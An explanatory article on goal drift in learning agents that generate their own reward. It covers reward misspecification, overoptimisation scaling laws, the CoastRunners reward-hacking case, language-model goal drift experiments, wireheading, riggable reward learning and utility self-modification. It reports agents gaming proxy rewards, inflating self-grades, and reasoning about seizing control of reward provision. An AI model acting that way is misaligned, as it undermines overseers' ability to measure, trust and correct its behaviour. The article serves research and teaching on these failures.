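# Goal drift in agents that learn from self-generated reward

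## What goal drift and self-generated reward mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward usually comes from outside the agent. For example, a game supplies a score, a person rates an answer, or a checking program runs the agent's code. Some agents compute part or all of their reward themselves. A robot may give itself a bonus for reaching places it has not visited before, and a language model may grade its own answers and then learn from the grades. Self-generated reward lets an agent keep learning where outside feedback is scarce, expensive or absent.

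Self-generated reward also gives the agent's goal a way to change. Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour, during further learning, comes to aim at something other than the goal an external teacher trained. The teacher may be a person, a program that checks answers, or an evolutionary process. Typically, the teacher's reward shapes the agent first, and the agent then keeps learning from its own reward, which only partly matches the teacher's goal.

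### Policy, reward and return

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, and learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most methods also give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay.

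Return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) used an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid. Each step forward gives a reward of −0.045, turning on the spot gives 0, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 when the agent reaches a green square. The discount factor is 0.99. An agent three steps from the green square receives −0.045, −0.045 and 0.355 (the caregiver's 0.4 minus 0.045 for the last step), so its return is −0.045 − 0.99 × 0.045 + 0.99² × 0.355, or about 0.26. Turning on the spot has a return of 0, so learning favours walking to the green square. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same walk would have a return of only 0.02.

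Without the caregiver, the walk earns nothing and carries a penalty of about 0.13, while turning on the spot still carries no penalty, so the best policy is to stay put. The agent in the experiment did learn to abandon the green square, and its performance fell rapidly to zero once the caregiver left. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not preserve a goal for its own sake, so if learning continues after the reward disappears, the behaviour tends to disappear too.

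### From the teacher's reward to the agent's own

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy was to let the agent carry a copy of the caregiver's reward. While the caregiver was present, the agent stored the rewards it received, and a second neural network learned to predict them from the situation and the action. After the caregiver left, the prediction served as the reward. The agent's total reward at each step is

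U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here only the cost of walking), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal copy. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With a well-trained copy, the agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. So a self-generated reward is not drift in itself, and in this case it prevented the original goal from fading.

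Other designs add an internal reward to the external one. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the usual form as a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, where r_int is the internal reward and r_ext the external one. Setting β to 0 replaces the external reward with the internal one. When both weights are above zero, the teacher's goal still influences the agent, but a large enough α can lead the agent to give up some of the task for more internal reward.

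### Three sources of self-generated reward

A learned copy of the teacher's reward, like the one above, starts out connected to the original goal because it was trained on the teacher's feedback. Its task is also easier than the policy's, since it only has to predict the reward for one action in one situation, while the policy has to choose a sequence of actions. If the copy works in unfamiliar surroundings before the policy does, the agent can keep learning there without a teacher. Otherwise, the agent will learn to pursue the copy's mistakes.

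Rewards from built-in drives, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, are less closely tied to any task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. Curiosity rewards novelty or surprise, and learning progress rewards improvement in the agent's own knowledge or skill. Empowerment rewards situations where the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to what happens next. It is defined as the maximum mutual information, in bits, between the agent's action and the state that follows. In a grid where moves are predictable, a square with four open neighbours has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a spot where every action leads to the same place has 0. The calculation does not involve the green square.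 Belikov points out that an agent with such a reward may settle in a small area that offers many options.

"Internal" and "intrinsic" mean slightly different things here. Aubret and colleagues give the example of hunger, which arises inside the body but counts as extrinsic motivation under their definition because it drives an animal towards something specific in the world, food. For goal drift, it is more useful to ask what computes the reward and how closely that reward follows the teacher's goal.

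Language models have made a third source common, the agent's own judgement or confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the confidence-based methods into two families. Certainty-based methods reward a model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next words. Ensemble-based methods have the model answer the same question many times, then give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. If five of eight attempts at a sum come out as 12, those five earn the reward whether or not 12 is correct. A model can also grade itself more directly, as in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), where the model writes an answer, gives itself a score between 0 and 1, and receives that score as its reward.

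He and colleagues also call their confidence rewards "intrinsic", which makes them easy to confuse with curiosity rewards. The two reward nearly opposite behavior, since a curious agent is rewarded for seeking out what it cannot yet predict, and a confidence-trained model for becoming surer of what it already tends to answer. Confidence is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and is a good one only while the model's confident answers are mostly right.

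### What can change

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot alter it at will. This applies even when the hardware that computes the reward is inside the robot. Self-generated rewards fit this convention imperfectly, some less well than others.

Some designs fix the internal reward and let only the policy learn. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial language model as the judge while the working copy trains. A given answer therefore gets the same reward at the end of training as at the start, which makes the reward curve easy to interpret. But freezing the judge doesn't correct its errors, and a policy that keeps improving against it has many opportunities to find them.

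The internal reward can also change during training. A curiosity bonus is meant to change, since a room that was novel on the first visit is no longer novel on the tenth. Other changes are accidental. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines image-generating systems in which the generator and its judge share some of their weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Each update to the generator changes these shared weights, which unintentionally changes the judge too. Having the judge use a frozen copy of the shared weights removes the effect.

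In other systems, the policy and the reward are meant to change together. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers over three rounds of training. They reasoned that a separate, frozen judge can never improve, and found that the model got better at both following instructions and judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a closed-loop version in which the reward for an answer in each round is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. The model's current preferences therefore determine what it learns to prefer next. When the policy and the reward change together, the result may be improvement or drift, and the reward curve alone can't be used to distinguish them because the reward is no longer a fixed measure of the policy.

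### Drift within one conversation

A language model can also drift from its goal without any learning. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Written instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. In some tests, news articles and emails then pushed the model to act against that goal. In others, the model first had to pursue profit as a temporary goal before switching back. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. The researchers suspect that models imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions, but call one of their main tests of this only suggestive. When they emptied the conversation history but left the portfolio unchanged, drift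 no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. They did not test goals acquired in training.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that models released in 2025 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of the same simulation under pressure. Yet several of them drifted when they had to continue a transcript in which a weaker model had already strayed, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily drop instructions that conflict with values such as security and privacy, and do so more often as the context fills up. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift over a conversation levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it. A reminder or a fresh conversation can plausibly correct this kind of drift because the model's weights have not changed, whereas drift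 through learning is in the weights and carries over to every new task.

### What a study can show

Experiments on drift through learning support conclusions that differ greatly in strength. A study may show that the reward no longer matched the task, that the agent competently pursues a new aim in new situations, or that the new aim persists after the original reward returns.

To show that an agent's reward has diverged from its task, an experimenter has to measure both in the same run. This requires an external anchor, a measure of success that the agent's own outputs and judgements cannot change. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used the number of times the agent reached the green square. When they trained the internal copy on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer goals because it had learned to walk in loops. This is reward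 hacking, in which an agent gains more of a proxy reward while doing worse at the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats the concept formally.

It still takes a comparison group to show how much of the gap between the two measures comes from the reward. In Africa and Ting's summarising task, a small model rewarded with its own grades overrated itself by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Ting class this as wireheading, which means raising the reward by controlling how it is measured. But a model that graded itself in the same way, with no effect on its reward, also overrated itself, by about 0.55.

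Weaker signs of goal drift are common. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), training the policy and reward together raised scores inside the training loop without a matching gain on a separate benchmark of 164 problems. The experiment used a single random seed, so small differences on the benchmark could be chance. The paper puts more weight on how far the policy's output probabilities had moved from their starting point, which shows that the policy changed but not what it now aims at.

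The loops in the grid don't show a new aim either. The agent may have learned a fixed sequence of turns that happens to score well, or it may have become worse at finding its way. To test for a new aim, an experimenter would place the agent in unfamiliar grids where the internal reward and the green square lie in different directions, with learning switched off so that it could not learn the answer during the test. The agent is pursuing the faulty copy's aim if it finds its way round new obstacles to whatever the copy rewards and passes an easily reached green square to get there, but not if it blunders about. An agent that pursued the copy's aim after its training scores had looked good would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations.

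Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested agents in new surroundings, using an internal reward that was a well-trained copy of the caregiver's. Agents that had learned on grids with one obstacle moved to grids with five and kept learning from the internal reward. They did better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that learned from the caregiver's true reward. Since success was also measured by the caregiver's reward, this is evidence that the original goal carried over to harder grids. It is not evidence either way about whether a drifted goal would carry over.

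Testing whether the new goal persists takes another stage of training, in which the experimenter restores the teacher's reward, switches off the self-generated one and lets learning continue. Leaving the self-generated reward on would spoil the test, because the agent would still be rewarded for its new behaviour. If the agent quickly returned to the green square, that would mean its policy had only been following whichever reward was available. If it returned as slowly as an untrained agent learns the task, that would suggest it had forgotten the task. The strongest evidence of persistence would be an agent that competently pursues the new goal for longer than an untrained agent needs to learn the old one.

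The agent may keep its new aim after the 0.4 reward is restored simply because it never goes near the green square, so it never collects the reward and can't learn from it. Starting some trials right beside the square would test this. If a few rewards there bring back the old behaviour, the agent had kept its new aim because of a lack of exploration.

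## How optimising part of a goal sacrifices the rest

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

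OpenAI's agent could earn reward by circling targets without doing the task. The score came from the game, but a reward that an agent computes itself can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI did not report whether the agent would have looked for targets to circle on an unfamiliar course, so it is unclear what goal the agent had learned.

The CoastRunners score is an example of reward misspecification, in which a reward does not fully express what its designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. The CoastRunners score changes that order by ranking a loop above a finished race, whereas doubling every score would leave the order intact and do no harm. The paper describes proxies as lossy compression because they reduce a goal with many sides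 to a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

### Rewards for steps along the way

DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's behaviour by reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour is best. In CoastRunners, the boat earned rewards from the targets every time it circled. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding the agent for progress and taking the reward back if it retreats, so going in circles brings no gain.

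Even a small reward for an intermediate step can make an agent abandon the final goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If a round trip to the final goal takes much more than 20 steps, waiting at the intermediate stage gives more reward per step. The best policy under the proxy is then to wait there forever, which resembles the over-collection of keys in later experiments.

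A loop alone doesn't prove that an agent is exploiting its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the boat race, in which arrow tiles on a small circuit give the reward. In one run GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking also earned more of the visible reward, averaging 24.07 against GPT-5-mini's 9.43. GPT-5-mini's strategy was therefore poor both for completing laps and for earning reward, whereas the loop in CoastRunners earned more reward than racing.

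Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in several such environments, and the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of the intended behaviour widened. They attribute this to the models committing early to strategies that earned high reward, before finding safer ones.

### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition based on pairs of policies. Let J(π) be the return that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

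J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. To raise that proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the counted rooms, and it can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so the value to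 the owner cannot fall.

The safety disappears once the robot can act probabilistically. Suppose it cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time. The proxy return is 0.9 and the true return is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning the attic every time and never the kitchen, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

The paper proves that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Each reward therefore has a direction of change in behaviour that raises its return fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, and the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly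 in any way, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. Limiting the agent to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still leaves room for small adjustments in every direction.

The paper proves that useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies, which may not include the small harmful adjustment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this proof: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. A neural network can change its action probabilities by tiny amounts, so the negative result is more relevant to most learning agents.

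The definition is strict, so knowing that a proxy is hackable gives little indication of how much harm to expect. The agent may never learn the harmful policy. The definition also counts pairs that hardly matter, as when a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and optimisation counts as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this second definition as less strict. For goal drift, a natural base policy is the one the agent had when its teacher's reward stopped.

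### Leaving out part of the goal

Neither definition explains why a proxy so often helps at first and does harm later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain this by limited resources. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as it can.

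Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the agent could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

A low value for one attribute may be acceptable if the others have gained enough. The second theorem gives the condition under which such gains cannot make up for the loss. Loosely, the condition is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy by any method eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level. Without the condition, an agent can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps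 returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes make up the proxy.

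### A worked example

A smaller case makes the turning point easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has 8 units of effort to divide between speed and care, and its teacher's goal is

Goal = √speed + √care

The agent starts with 1 unit of effort on speed, 1 on care and 6 idle. Because the proxy measures only speed, the agent first spends the idle effort on speed and then shifts effort from care to speed.

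| Speed | Care | Idle | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3.65 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.83 |

While idle effort remains, more speed doesn't reduce care, so raising the proxy also raises the goal. At 7 units of speed, the idle effort is gone. A little more speed then adds about 0.19 per unit to the goal, while the care it replaces was adding 0.5. From there on, the goal falls while the proxy keeps rising.

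The agent helps at first only because it uses the idle effort before taking any from care, and the proxy does not reward that order. At the start, moving the single unit of care to speed would raise the proxy from 1 to 2, just as using an idle unit would, but it would cut the goal from 2 to about 1.41. In part of their analysis, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming the agent is efficient, meaning it does not reduce an omitted attribute if it can reach the same proxy score without doing so. Without that assumption, in their worst case the agent does harm from the first step.

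The goal is still higher in the last row of the table than in the first. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible outcome, which cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. Their baseline is what would have happened with no agent. If the first row of the table represents that baseline, the agent has done some good overall, though less than if it had stopped earlier.

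An agent that a teacher has already trained well has no such protection, because it starts at the best division of effort, 4 units each, which gives a goal value of 4. If it then learns from the speed proxy alone, each unit it moves from care to speed lowers the goal value, to 3.97, 3.86, 3.65 and finally 2.83. The first unit lowers it by only 0.03 and the last by 0.82. Drift away from a well-learned goal could therefore be hard to notice until most of the neglected part is gone.

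### When an omission does little harm

The argument depends on speed and care drawing on the same supply of effort. If care had its own supply, the agent could put all 8 units into speed while care stayed at 1, and the goal would rise to 3.83 along with the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the counted attributes as the person does, gains in the proxy are gains in utility. Holding the omitted attributes constant is difficult because there are many of them and nobody has listed them for the agent.

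Diminishing returns also matter, because each extra unit of speed is worth less than the one before, so a trade that begins as a good one eventually becomes a bad one. If the goal were speed plus care, without the square roots, moving the last unit from care to speed would leave the total at 8. If speed counted double, the move would raise the total. Constant returns don't always prevent a loss, though, since the same move would lower the total from 9 to 8 if care counted double.

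The loss from neglecting part of a goal depends on how low that part can fall and how much the goal falls with it. Here care cannot fall below zero, and the goal cannot fall below 2.83 once all the effort is on speed. If the goal were the sum of the logarithms of speed and care, it would fall without limit as care approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem likewise requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

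A person can also change the proxy before the losses grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an efficient agent improves the outcome, at least for small changes, if its proxy counts the attributes that currently give the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, the proxy should switch from speed to care when the idle effort runs out. They also prove that repeating these updates while holding the omitted attributes constant leads to the best outcome, which here is the even split. But the updates have to come from someone who knows the full goal, and an agent that keeps learning after its teacher has left may have no such person.

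### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

A learned reward model usually doesn't omit part of the goal by design, but it can produce a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this effect. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used its choices to train and validate smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, which served as an external anchor because it took no part in that optimisation.

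They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning the proxy's score changes the language model's weights. To measure how far the optimised policy had moved from the original, they used the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

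Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

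Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although the proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

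Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall if the errors are normally distributed, because the true score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation moves the answers away from the kind the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They note that this resembles a proxy that omits relevant features. The shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right, either here or for language models whose performance rises and then falls as they train on their own confidence.

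Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can move the peak. If a designer does this at k evenly spaced points along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term βd log k, so the final gold score is higher. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation. Their gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiments could not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

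### How much optimisation is safe

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that it follows the same formula as in reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as

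√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence the designer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Choosing the best of N random candidates gives a gain that grows only as the square root of log N, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In its simplest form, the rule implies that increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent.

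Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, only slightly more than the 99.0 per cent explained by a plain logarithm. The formula's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the result still needs testing on a policy that keeps learning.

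A reward model's accuracy before it is used to train a policy is a poor guide to how well it will work during that training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges, and rated the results with a fixed, larger evaluator. Judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with a judge that had no special training was rated 542. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a limited check with another evaluator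 was inconclusive.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent optimising a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes will fall below a chosen safety threshold unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but real preferences probably generalise in ways that the model leaves out.

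The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. If some of the policies available at the start are better than others, even a little information about people's preferences can produce a proxy that improves on the starting point, as long as the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. Marklund and colleagues suggest stopping early or keeping the policy close to a base policy. Their theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In the worked example, the agent should stop at 7 units of speed, but the proxy rises just as steadily after that point as before it, so someone would have to measure care as well to know when to stop.

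## Would an agent pursue, protect or change its own reward?

In the example with speed and care, the proxy was fixed, and the agent could raise its score only by shifting its effort. An agent that computes its own reward may also be able to alter the calculation, feed it false information, or influence the feedback from which it learns what to value. Theorists have proved that some agents would do these things and that others would not. The proofs are compatible because they concern agents that judge their plans differently, so much of the dispute is about which kind of agent training produces.

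### When controlling the measurement is the best policy

Wireheading takes its name from experiments in 1954, when Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. The rats quickly became addicted to pressing it and even forgot to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019).

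Africa and Ting prove a lemma about when an artificial agent would do best to behave like the rats. In their model, the reward depends on what a sensor or grader reports about the world. Task actions can change the report only by changing the world, but one other action changes the report directly. The lemma assumes that

- rewards lie between 0 and 1
- the manipulating action always brings a reward of 1
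- task actions bring at most r on average, where r is less than 1
- the manipulating action is available in every situation.

An agent that manipulates the report at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, since no single reward exceeds 1. If the agent first takes one honest action, its return is at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

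Since r is less than 1, the difference is positive, and the optimal policy manipulates the report from the first step. For example, suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Honest work then has a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and manipulation has a return of 10. Even one honest step before switching to manipulation lowers the return from 10 to 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

A language model that grades its own answers fits the lemma's assumptions closely, because it can always give itself a grade of 1. A nonsense answer with that grade earns the same reward as a correct one. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not worse answers, although the reward no longer gives the model an incentive to write good ones.

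Many other agents would need some preparation before they could manipulate anything. Suppose the agent must first walk to the sensor and receives no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, a two-step walk gives a return of 8.1, compared with 8 for doing the intended task, so the walk is still worthwhile. A three-step walk gives only 7.29. With a discount factor of 0.99, a walk of up to 22 steps is worthwhile. Agents that give more weight to later rewards therefore have more reason to seek out the sensor.

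The lemma describes the optimal policy, which training may never find. Many algorithms learn only from actions the agent has tried. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between honest work, with a reward of 0.8, and manipulation, with a reward of 1, and let p be the probability that it manipulates. In a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities in the direction that raises average reward, the average push towards manipulation is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.2. This is 0.05 when p is a half, about 0.0002 when p is one in a thousand, and 0 when p is 0. A self-grading model will probably write a 1 occasionally from the start, so it can discover the benefit, as the two small models in Africa and Ting's experiments had the chance to do. A robot that would have to open its own casing to manipulate its reward may never discover the benefit.

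An agent that reasons about where its reward comes from may not need trial and error to learn to interfere with it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that has to work out from observations what its reward stands for. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of sending the reward.

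### Steering what the reward will become

An agent may also influence its reward while it is still learning what the reward should be. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking is the easier career, so a child who values banking will get a reward of 10, while a child who values medicine will get 1. The child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", so if it wants the highest eventual reward, it will ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its reward function when it chose which parent to ask.

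Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals what both already think.

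A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then plays to lose.

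An agent with a riggable process can even choose an action that is certain to do worse than an alternative by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up valuing. Asking her is now worse than asking the father by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

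They also trained agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two functions, so walking straight to the money earned a nominal 4.9. Fetching the stethoscope, the right thing to do, would have earned 0.9. Rigging therefore doesn't require a perfect planner. But the grid had only twelve squares, so the agent could try nearly everything, and the designers had built in the rule by which answers changed its reward.

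Their remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy, such as always asking the mother. They compare this to a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own, but doing so gains it nothing if it must maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The drawback is that the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. A learned copy of a teacher's reward is also riggable if the agent's behaviour determines which situations the teacher judges.

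### Judging the future by present values

The child asks the mother because it judges each option by the reward function it will have afterwards. An agent that judged by its present function would have no such reason to change it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare the two kinds of agent formally. Each agent has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and can replace it at any step. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories after each step, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions in force at each step, the agents maximise the expected values of

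Hedonistic agent: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Realistic agent: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The hedonistic agent does best by installing a function that gives every outcome a score of 1. Its return is then 1/(1 − γ), the same as for wireheading in the dominance lemma. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it install such a function. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it would foresee that its later self would stop trying to win, and its present function gives that a lower score.

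Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only changes that leave its later actions optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard (2011) had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. The 2016 proof also covers changes that leave the agent no better or worse off. It requires that the agent judge outcomes by its present function and foresee how a modification would change its later actions. The paper's "ignorant" agent lacks this foresight, so it is indifferent to modification and may damage itself by accident.

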